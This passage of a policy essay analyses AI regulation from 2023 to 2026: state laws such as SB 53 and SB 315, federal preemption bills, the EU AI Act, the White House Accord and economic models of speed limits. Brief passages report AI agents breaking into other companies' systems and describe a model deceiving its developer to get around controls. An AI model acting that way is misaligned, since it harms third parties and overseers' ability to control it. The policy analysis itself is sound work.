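Illinois's legislature then went further than either state by passing SB 315 in 2026, which requires the largest labs to undergo independent audits as well as publish much the same documents. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, counts it among the existing state laws. California had dropped audits from its rules in 2025, so Illinois's decision to require them a year later is the opposite of what the race argument predicts.

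### What the laws make labs disclose

The three state laws require large labs to publish a safety framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the framework, a lab explains what it would count as a catastrophic risk, how it would reduce that risk, how it protects its models from theft, and how it decides whether a model is safe to use, including inside the company. The lab must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report covers basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, as well as the lab's risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it.

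| Law | Anyone can read | The government receives | Deadline for serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Incident reports, and details of the lab's ownership and business | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
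| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | Much the same as in New York | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| European Union, AI Act | Summary of the training data | Incident reports, and technical documents on request | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's summaries on internal use, which labs send to the state every three months, are the most relevant to the information gap, but the public doesn't see them. Labs can also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. The European Union's AI Office can learn more than an American state can about how a lab built its model, because the technical documents cover the training process and the computing power used. The office must keep trade secrets confidential.

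A lab can obey these laws without disclosing much. Bullock's example is Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand as much detail as other labs provide. Illinois might learn more from its audits, but the labs choose and pay the auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers unless someone sets standards for them, and SB 315 doesn't explicitly give the state the power to set those standards.

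### Attempts to override state laws

Technology companies have pressed Congress for a single set of national rules that would override, or preempt, state laws. They came closest in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban would have replaced state laws with almost no national rules. Its supporters in the Senate tried shortening it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

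That vote is evidence that the industry can't block everything it dislikes, but it doesn't show that senators wanted strict rules. Some objected to Congress taking power away from the states, and others wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on copying musicians' voices. A senator could vote against the ban and still oppose every proposal to regulate frontier labs.

Republican leaders later tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but dropped it again, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported. On December 11, 2025, Trump instead issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It set up a group of government lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

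The administration followed this with a proposal for national legislation in March 2026 and a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws without a statute.

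Pressure of this kind may work even without a court ruling. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notifying people. According to EPIC, the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it.

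Each attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws has been narrower than the last. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws only if they specifically regulated the development of AI models, and only for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

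In return, it would create federal duties stronger than any state's. Every six months, large labs would have to let a licensed auditor see unredacted documents and judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year, ten times what Congress set aside for it in 2024, and could order extra audits after an incident. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for what labs publish, so a framework like xAI's might no longer be enough.

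Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He expects courts to find that it preempts more than the three state laws on frontier models. He also found that the draft doesn't clearly require a lab to improve its precautions when an auditor reports that they are inadequate.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it counts some deception by a model as a reportable incident. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the new definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around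 controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In November Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. This would make the federal law a minimum standard for every state, whereas the industry wanted it to be a maximum. Congress has not passed any version, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

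OpenAI changed its position too. In June it published a plan for federal rules that would adopt recent and pending state laws, a method it called "reverse federalism", according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. This could be a victory for the states, since a leading lab now accepts rules much like theirs. It could also mean that the rules place very little burden on the lab. xAI's experience with SB 53 suggests the second explanation is at least partly right.

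### Europe added rules, then delayed some

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about how people use AI, concentrating on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, school admissions and policing. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and the draft did not mention the type of AI behind it, as Deccan Herald reported in late 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist advising the Commission, had warned about this gap and sent back 20 pages of comments.

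Legislators then tried to add rules for general-purpose models. By October 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules, fearing that these would hold back their own start-ups. The final law, which came into force in August 2024, still places binding duties on developers of these models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

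So the part of the law aimed at frontier labs became stricter while the industry was growing quickly. This fits the case in Callander's race where policymakers are winning, because they had learned from a product in wide use and could still act on what they learned.

The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign but must still follow the law.

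The rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package to simplify digital laws. The European Parliament and the member states backed new dates in spring 2026. Most high-risk uses now have until December 2027, and AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices has until August 2028.

The delay fits the race argument, but companies other than frontier labs also wanted it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause. Many of these companies use AI or build it into their products. The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards for compliance were not ready.

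### From federal orders to a voluntary accord

The US government started with voluntary rules. In July 2023, leading AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House, including testing by outsiders, which most of them were already doing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the method "brilliant" because officials asked companies what they could do and then pushed them to do more.

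Biden went further that October with an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in a later order on state laws he called it an attempt to "paralyze" the industry. The revocation ended American labs' main federal disclosure duty while their models were improving rapidly.

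The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Bullock writes that officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months began to talk about balancing innovation and safety. They even considered requiring a licence for each model before release, as drug regulators do for medicines. In June a new order called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. That month the government also restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 using export controls, which were not designed for this purpose. These let it act without Congress, but Bullock notes that the company got no due process.

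In September the White House went back to seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.

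The one-page Accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking other systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It is not a law, and it mentions possible future "laws or regulations" without saying what they would contain. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

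It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed on some with the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
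| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet all these deadlines without becoming much safer, because it picks its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or show them to the government, whereas Biden's order had given the government safety test results.

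The Accord is still tougher than what the same administration wanted in 2025, when it was trying to remove state rules and offered no federal ones. The task force that oversees it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, but it is also meant to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). These purposes may conflict, and the administration's more frequent talk of risk does not necessarily mean it has decided to regulate.

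### Did competition with China weaken the rules?

Governments might weaken AI rules because they fear a foreign rival, even if their own companies have no political power. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

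Abiri rejects the argument that deregulation would bring lasting security. A country that moved faster would have to stay ahead, but the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that weaker oversight makes cyberattacks and biological weapons harder to prevent.

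The shrinking gap may not persuade a government that fears China. A lead of a few months is easier to lose than a lead of several years, so officials may become even less willing to risk a delay. Abiri's argument is stronger for keeping disclosure rules than for keeping a ban on release. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, whereas a ban could keep a model off the market while a rival sells its own.

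Fear of China probably influenced federal policy, since Trump's order on state laws gives American AI dominance as its purpose. It can't have been decisive in the Senate in 2025, when supporters of the moratorium cited China and lost 99–1. Its influence is also hard to separate from the industry's. If OpenAI persuades a senator by talking about China, both the company and the fear have had an effect.

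In Europe, the feared rival is often the United States. Companies warned EU officials that strict rules would leave Europe behind the United States, and warned US officials that China might pull ahead. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments compete through their rules while companies try to turn that competition to their advantage. A government may then weaken a rule to keep companies from leaving for other countries, even if nobody in the country has lobbied against the rule.

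### Party, ideology and fear of lost growth

Party politics explains some of the federal changes, because a Republican president revoked a Democratic president's order, but not what happened in the states. Newsom, Hochul and Polis are all Democrats, and each rejected or weakened an AI law that a Democratic legislature had passed. The 99–1 vote also crossed party lines.

Ideology may matter more than party. Trump's administration opposed AI regulation from its first week, and Polis has long been wary of regulating technology. Politicians like these would have resisted strict rules even if the industry had been poor. But ideology alone can't explain why the administration became more worried in 2026, when the same people were in office but the evidence about AI had changed.

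Fear of slowing growth is harder to treat as a rival explanation. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Callander counts jobs and money among the sources of political power, so a governor who protects them is behaving as Callander predicts. In contrast, France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules in 2023 to help start-ups that were still small, so their companies' weakness was the reason for lenient rules.

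Some early laws also had defects. Colorado's governor asked for changes from the start, and Europe's high-risk rules depended on standards that didn't exist. Defects explain why a government changed a law, but not why the replacement required less. New York, for example, could have clarified its ban on dangerous releases instead of removing it.

### Which cases fit the prediction?

| Case | What happened | Does it fit? |
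|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | Ban on dangerous releases and audits gave way to disclosure | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Ban removed and fines cut by 90% before it took effect | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act | Postponed, then replaced by a weaker law | Yes |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed by a year or more | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Absent from the 2021 draft, in force since 2025 | No |
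| Illinois, SB 315 | Added audits to rules like California's | No |
| Federal preemption | Narrower in each new bill, and never passed | No |
| Federal rules for labs | Binding reports revoked in 2025, voluntary promises added in 2026 | Partly |

In the cases that fit, California and New York gave up rules that could have stopped a lab from releasing a model but kept rules that require it to disclose information. The industry seems to have been much better at defeating restrictions than disclosure requirements. Policymakers who gain information but lose the power to restrict anything are still losing the race Callander describes.

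Most of the American evidence to the contrary dates from after April 2026, when Mythos and then the agents' break-ins made the risks easier to see. Visible harm seems to have strengthened the case for regulation faster than growth has strengthened the industry. Nobody can tell yet whether this will last, and Congress has still not passed anything.

Eight cases are too few to establish the cause, and they aren't independent. New York copied much of SB 53, and Bullock found passages in the Great American AI Act that match it almost word for word. If California had enacted SB 1047 instead, the other laws might also have been stricter. The industry's wealth, the abilities of its models and the public's worries all grew in the same few years, so it is hard to tell which changed a given law. The list also leaves out bills that supporters never introduced because they expected to lose.

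A defender of Callander could say that the rules of 2026 are stronger but lag further behind what the technology requires. That may be true, since models have improved much faster than the law has changed. But confirming it requires knowing how strict the rules should be, which policymakers are still trying to find out.

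## Which rules can be set before the risks are known?

Policymakers who wait for evidence before writing any rules may no longer have the votes to pass them, but some of the detailed rules they write now will be wrong. A good first rule would need little knowledge to write, produce evidence about the technology, and still work after the industry became stronger, but no single rule does well on all three.

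| First rule | What the regulator must already know | What it teaches | Can a stronger industry undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing duties | Which developers to cover | What the labs know | Yes, but it has less reason to |
| A cap on use that rises with the evidence | Rough odds and size of the harm | How a limited group of users fares | Yes, by forcing the cap up |
| A delay for the most dangerous sectors | Which sectors those are | Little about the delayed sectors | Yes, one sector at a time |
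| A restriction that starts at a stated trigger | What a warning sign looks like | Nothing by itself | Yes, but it has to win a vote |

### A cap that rises with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who faces a better-informed firm. The firm's technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody may know which. In each period the firm decides how far to scale it up, and it can never scale it back down. Both sides learn as use grows and as time passes, but the firm always learns at least as much as the regulator. The firm also wants to scale up faster than society would like, because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

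In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any pattern of growth. It doesn't know what extra information the firm has or how little the firm cares about harm, so it looks for the policy with the best worst case. They find that the regulator should work out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself, using only its own information, and make that speed the limit. The limit changes as the regulator learns. The firm pays nothing and can go slower if it likes.

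In this example with invented numbers, a regulator can allow an AI tutor in no schools, 10% of schools or all of them. The tutor has a 20% chance of being harmful. In each of two years, use in all schools brings a gain of 1 if the tutor is safe and a net loss of 3 if it is harmful. The second year counts 90% as much as the first. If the tutor is harmful and at least 10% of schools use it, the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the harm by the second year.

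Releasing the tutor everywhere at once is worth 0.38. A regulator in charge of the product would do better to start with 10% of schools and expand to all of them only if no harm was found, which is worth 0.44. The speed limit is therefore 10% in the first year and, in the second, 100% if the regulator has found no harm and 10% otherwise. Without a limit, a firm that bore only a third of the loss would release the tutor everywhere at once.

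| What the firm knows | Value to society without a limit | Value with the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| No more than the regulator | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Whether the tutor is safe, from the start | 1.52 | 0.80 |

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other policy guarantees society more than the speed limit does. In the example, no policy can guarantee more than 0.44, because the firm may know no more than the regulator, and then the regulator can't do better than running the product itself. The speed limit never delivers less than 0.44. The firm is less cautious than society, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, society would want it to slow down too.

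A good guarantee can still come with a large loss. If the firm knows the tutor is safe, the limit keeps a good product out of most schools for a year, and society loses 0.90. The gap in the table is only 0.72 because it allows for the 20% chance that the tutor is harmful. The regulator can't avoid this loss by asking the firm, because a firm with an unsafe tutor might also say its tutor is safe.

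The second theorem shows that, if there are finitely many possible scales of use, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would still want to follow it at every later stage. In the example, if the regulator finds no harm in the first year of use, its estimate of the risk falls to 11%. Full use is then worth 0.56 a year, so the regulator wants to raise the limit as planned. If it finds harm, it wants to keep the limit at 10%. A policy that also paid the firm for expanding up to the limit could offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to cancel the payments, because they would encourage a firm with private bad news to keep expanding.

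### A limit the industry can break

A regulator may be unable to keep a speed limit even if it wants to. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm that exceeds the limit faces an infinite penalty and cannot lobby to raise the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would monitor and enforce it.

Suppose the industry could force the tutor into every school in the second year even after the regulator had found it harmful. The speed limit would then be worth only 0.20. Society would have done better to release the tutor everywhere at once than to give up most of a year's benefits for information it couldn't use. In this example, the limit is worth having only if the industry's chance of overriding the regulator is below about 26%.

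A speed limit gives the regulator some political protection because it leaves the industry with fewer customers to mobilise, though not necessarily less money.

Enforcement also depends on what the limit covers. A lab that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count its users, and a regulator can check the count. *The Closing Window* recommends restricting training instead for models that could cause a catastrophe. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running one takes only a few, so large training runs would be much easier for inspectors to monitor than every copy in use. No one yet knows how to verify that a lab has deleted all its copies of a model, either.

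### Why a tax may not be enough

Economists often prefer taxes to caps because a tax lets firms use what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how badly a tax can work when a firm knows more than the regulator and potential damage grows quickly.

Suppose that with each further step in developing a technology, the firm gains 1 if the technology is good and loses 1 if it is harmful. Society shares these gains and losses, but a harmful technology also does it damage equal to the square of the number of steps. A firm that sees a 10% chance of harm expects to gain 0.8 from every step, so it never wants to stop. Society's expected result is −2 after 10 steps and −920 after 100. A tax of 0.5 per step would still leave the firm ahead, and a tax high enough to stop every firm that sees any chance of harm would also stop firms whose technology was almost certainly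 good.

The danger is a firm that is only mildly optimistic. Each year without a disaster makes it a little more confident, enough for the firm to continue but not enough for a regulator with the same information to let it. This plausibly describes technologies whose harms are rare and enormous.

The 2024 policy charges the firm a fixed fee to take part and nothing for each further step, but sets a hard quota. Before reaching the quota, the firm can stop if it learns something bad. At the quota, it must stop however confident it is, because the regulator can't tell whether that confidence is well-founded or only mild. If the regulator learns too, it should move the quota, but only in response to its own evidence and not the firm's assurances.

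Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try new products within set limits before the full rules apply. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. But real sandboxes are usually voluntary, and a firm that can sell its product without entering one faces no quota.

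### Delaying the most dangerous uses

Acemoglu and Lensman use the term "regulatory sandbox" for a different policy. Their policy lets sectors adopt the technology freely if it could do only limited damage there, and makes the most dangerous sectors wait until a set date. They prove that if firms in every sector bear only part of the damage they cause, some policy of this kind is better than no regulation.

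Delaying AI adoption in particular sectors can work where a uniform tax fails, because the tax slows every sector down but can't change the order in which they adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax might stop a small firm from automating its invoices while the platforms carried on, whereas a delay can target the platforms specifically.

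To ban AI only from dangerous sectors, a regulator has to know which sectors are dangerous, which is much of what it is trying to find out. The regulator would also learn little about AI in a sector where AI is banned. This doesn't matter in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because evidence arrives with time whether or not anyone uses AI.

Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, with the new technology growing at 2.6% a year, a sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times its output should wait about 35 years. Few governments could keep a restriction in place that long against companies that wanted to sell to hospitals or schools. The companies wouldn't need to defeat the whole policy, since each sector could lobby for its own exemption.

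### Information first

Winter and Bullock favour gathering information and building expertise before imposing strict rules. Because they think that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, they want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing for it, even on programmes with only a 5% chance of helping.

The tutor example supports starting with disclosure rules when the firm knows more than the regulator. If the regulator could verify everything a fully informed firm knew, it could allow a safe tutor everywhere at once and keep a harmful one out, so society would get 1.52 instead of 0.80. If the firm knew no more than the regulator, society would get 0.44 with or without disclosure.

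Disclosure laws also require less foresight from legislators than other rules do. A legislature that makes labs report serious incidents has to define an incident and decide which labs to cover, but it doesn't need to know how dangerous AI is. *The Closing Window* proposes going further by requiring reports on capabilities and stocks of chips, and perhaps placing inspectors permanently inside labs, as the United States does at nuclear plants.

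Winter and Bullock point out that disclosure rules can pass, while a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future. But disclosure laws may survive a powerful industry's opposition because they restrict so little, which weakens the political case for them. California and New York ended up with disclosure after giving up stronger rules. If Callander is right, a government that collects information for five years before asking for the power to use it may act too late. A disclosure law should therefore state from the start what will happen if the disclosures are alarming.

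### Restrictions that start by themselves

AI companies already make conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". For example, a developer might promise to add security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or said they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. So the triggers can work, but the companies choose them and can change them. A legislature could write the same kind of rule into law and let the regulator judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

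A rule's trigger has to be measurable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom consulted after his veto, describes thresholds as a compromise between what matters and what can be measured. Most AI laws use a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to count, but such thresholds go out of date.

- Training runs keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing power used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a model exactly at a threshold today would be a tenth of the size of the largest models in 20 months. The EU can update its threshold, but its law has no formula for doing so automatically.
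- Developers also need less computing power each year for the same result. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of between 3 and 60 times less, so a model well below the threshold may soon be as capable as one that was above it.

A model can also become more capable after training if it gets more computing power for each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold places any duty on this kind of use, but suggests keeping training thresholds as a first screen. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) proposes triggers more directly tied to the danger, such as a test that reveals sophisticated deception, use in a new high-stakes setting or a pattern of incidents.

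A sensible law could use computing power to determine which models the regulator tests, and a bad test result or a serious incident would then stop any wider release until the regulator had completed a review. Labs would dispute the tests, but the restriction would stay in force while they did.

### Who gains from deadlock?

Callander and Martin (2017), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, use the term "policy decay" for the way a law fits less well as technology and society change. Legislators could in principle repair the law, but Callander and Martin (2024) argue in *Policy Decay and Political Competition* that the majority party can use the need for repair to push its own proposals, which gives the minority a reason to obstruct.

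AI changes quickly, so laws about it will probably become outdated quickly. Policymakers can't count on a later legislature to update them, so they need to consider what will happen if it doesn't.

| What the law provides | What happens in a deadlock | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| A safety rule expires on a set date | The rule disappears | The industry |
| A permission to expand expires on a set date | Expansion stops | The public if the product is harmful, and rival firms in any case |
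| A fixed rule stays in force | The rule goes out of date | Often the firms that have learned to work around it |
| A restriction starts at a trigger | The restriction starts | The public, if the trigger is a good one |
| A cap rises every year | The cap rises | The industry |

These defaults matter because blocking a law is usually easier than passing one. Suppose the AI industry could block 60% of the bills it opposed but pass only 20% of the bills it wanted. If the regulator found the tutor harmful and needed a new law to keep it out of the other schools, the industry would have a 60% chance of blocking that law, and the speed limit would be worth 0.30. If the limit stayed in place unless the legislature voted to lift it, the industry would have a 20% chance of getting it lifted, and the limit would be worth 0.39. Releasing the tutor everywhere at once is worth 0.38, so in this example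 the speed limit is better only if it stays in place by default.

Recent experience suggests that the industry has a harder time blocking AI rules that apply unless legislators act, but a legislature can still change those rules. State AI laws have survived so far because the industry needed Congress to override them and Congress couldn't agree to do so. Colorado and the European Union, however, both postponed rules that were due to start automatically.

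Expiry dates can help a rule pass. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) summarises work by the economists Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper, who found that legislators may oppose a change they want now because it will become the starting point for later negotiations. If legislators could credibly agree that a rule was temporary, they might respond faster to new conditions.

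American states have tried expiry dates on a large scale through sunset laws, mostly for agencies. According to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, several states had repealed or softened these laws by the 1990s. Where there was no real chance of termination, sunset reviews brought only marginal gains, and agencies learned how to get through them. But where there is a real chance, a useful safety rule can lapse because two parties can't agree on a replacement.

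Expiry dates are safer on permissions and exemptions than on protections. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, would override state laws on AI development for only three years. If Congress then did nothing, the states would get their powers back.

### Do early rules freeze mistakes?

Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is "stickier" than people expect. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress passed it to regulate home taping, but personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. An early AI rule could become obsolete just as quickly. It could also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers and may have helped write the rule.

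An unnecessary reporting duty wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary ban can keep a good medical product from patients for years. The objection to setting rules before the risks are known therefore applies much more strongly to bans than to disclosure requirements. Legislatures can also exempt small firms from the heaviest duties, as California did.

Speed limits are harder to set in a real market than in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which has only one firm. With several firms, a regulator that capped total use would have to divide the cap among them. Allocating it by current market share would protect the leaders from newcomers. A separate cap for each product would leave newcomers room to grow, but many small products could together reach every school.

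Two simulation studies from 2026 examine how quickly fixed rules lose their effect. The first, Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, models markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error and by copying successful rivals. The firms can do more than the law requires, stay just inside the limit, look for loopholes or break the law openly.

| Rule | Firms just inside the legal limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
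|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise and updated | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise and updated, with partly random audits and a check on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

When a rule is precise, firms know exactly where the limit is, so more of them move up to it. Updating the rule reduced harm a little, but many firms moved to the new limit. Most of the reduction came from the check on actual harm, which let the regulator step in even when a firm had technically complied. Removing that check raised harm to 0.197, while removing the random element from the audits raised it only to 0.179. Even the best design only brought harm back to about the level under the vague rule.

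The simulation assumes the costs and harms of each kind of behaviour, and makes staying near the limit cheaper for firms and worse for consumers. Gaming follows from those assumptions, but the simulation can't show how common it is. It also leaves out courts and lobbying. Still, it gives a reason to doubt a law that relies on one published number, such as a quantity of computing power.

In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used records of 80,100 games in which 13 AI models bargained, negotiated or tried to persuade one another. A simulated regulator chose the rules of each market, such as how many rounds the parties had, to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible. The researchers then added a new model to the choices available in more than 50,000 comparisons. In 43% to 53% of them, the regulator's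 old rule was no longer the best one.

Releasing a new model could change what each side earned even if nobody ended up using it. In one example, two parties, Alice and Bob, earned 0.49 and 0.50. Alice then released a model that would have made the existing market less fair, so the regulator changed the rules. Neither side used the model under the new rules, but Alice's earnings rose to 0.52 and Bob's fell to 0.46. Such cases became more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, they rose from 25% to 41% of the releases that helped one side and hurt the other.

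These results are about rules for trading between AI agents, which are very different from safety rules for frontier labs. The regulator in them also knows every outcome in advance and changes the rules for the slightest improvement. In the example, the new rule scored 0.990 for fairness, and the old one would have scored 0.976. A real regulator might reasonably have kept the old rule for such a small gain, and Alice could not then have gained from a change. Rules that adapt to every release may be easier to manipulate than rules that change only after a significant harm or a clear test result.

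### What should come first?

The evidence favours roughly this order:

1. Pass duties to disclose, report incidents and admit outside testers. Put a trigger in the same law, so that a bad enough result stops wider release until the regulator has reviewed it.
2. Run limited trials of uses whose harms a small group can reveal, and cap each use at the size its trial needs.
3. Raise each cap when the regulator's own evidence supports it, and keep it in place if the legislature can't agree.
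4. Delay whole sectors only after there is evidence that harm there would be severe and hard to undo.

The order depends on limited use being safe enough to learn from. If a model could cause a catastrophe the first time someone ran it, policymakers would have to limit training before they had the evidence. *The Closing Window* recommends tracking chips now for a similar reason.

Capping use also assumes that small trials will reveal harms. If a harm appears only after years of wide use, as harm to wages or children's writing might, regulators will either hold back a useful product for a long time or raise the caps before anyone knows enough.

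Given what happened in California and New York, the most doubtful assumption is that policymakers can pass the first step with its trigger intact. The industry's unpopularity after the 2026 elections may have improved the odds. Disclosure alone would still be worth having, but legislators would have to win a later vote on restrictions against a larger industry.

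## Can institutions keep AI firms' market power out of politics?

Even a well-designed rule needs somebody to keep enforcing it once the industry has grown. Callander sketches two ways to keep that growth from determining policy. Legislators could give decisions about AI to an agency that companies find harder to influence than a legislature. They could also shape the industry so that money, jobs and public sympathy aren't all concentrated in the same companies.

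### Handing AI to an agency

Legislators who want to overrule an independent agency usually have to pass a law. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an industry with only 51 friendly senators would still fall short. In the earlier worked example, this requirement would lower s, the measure of how readily growth becomes power. But it also makes it harder for legislators to fix an agency that the industry has captured.

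Callander thinks capture is less likely if the legislature creates a new agency just for AI. A smaller step would be to assign AI to an existing agency before companies can choose one. Many American agencies have overlapping powers, which lets companies and campaigners "venue shop", or take an issue to whichever agency is most likely to favour them.

Venue shopping can let a company choose a more lenient regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a very large American mortgage lender, changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would oversee it. That office was funded by fees from the companies it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis.

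AI companies already deal with several agencies, including the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Security Agency. The agency in charge will tend to notice the harms it knows best. Intelligence officers would probably spot a model that can break into power stations but miss one that stops children learning to write. Callander asks whether legislators would prefer lawyers, economists, social theorists or engineers to run AI policy, and points out that they can choose in advance.

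When one agency is in charge, companies can't choose their regulator, but they also need to win over only one set of officials. If that agency stops working, there may be nobody else with the power to step in.

### What happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Callander asks readers to imagine how finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the industry's malpractice in the 2000s. The bureau oversees companies that offer mortgages, student loans and other financial products. Congress created it in 2010, in response to the financial crisis, and tried hard to protect it. The director served a five-year term, and the president could dismiss the director only for a good reason. The bureau drew its budget from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, so it didn't have to ask Congress for money every year.

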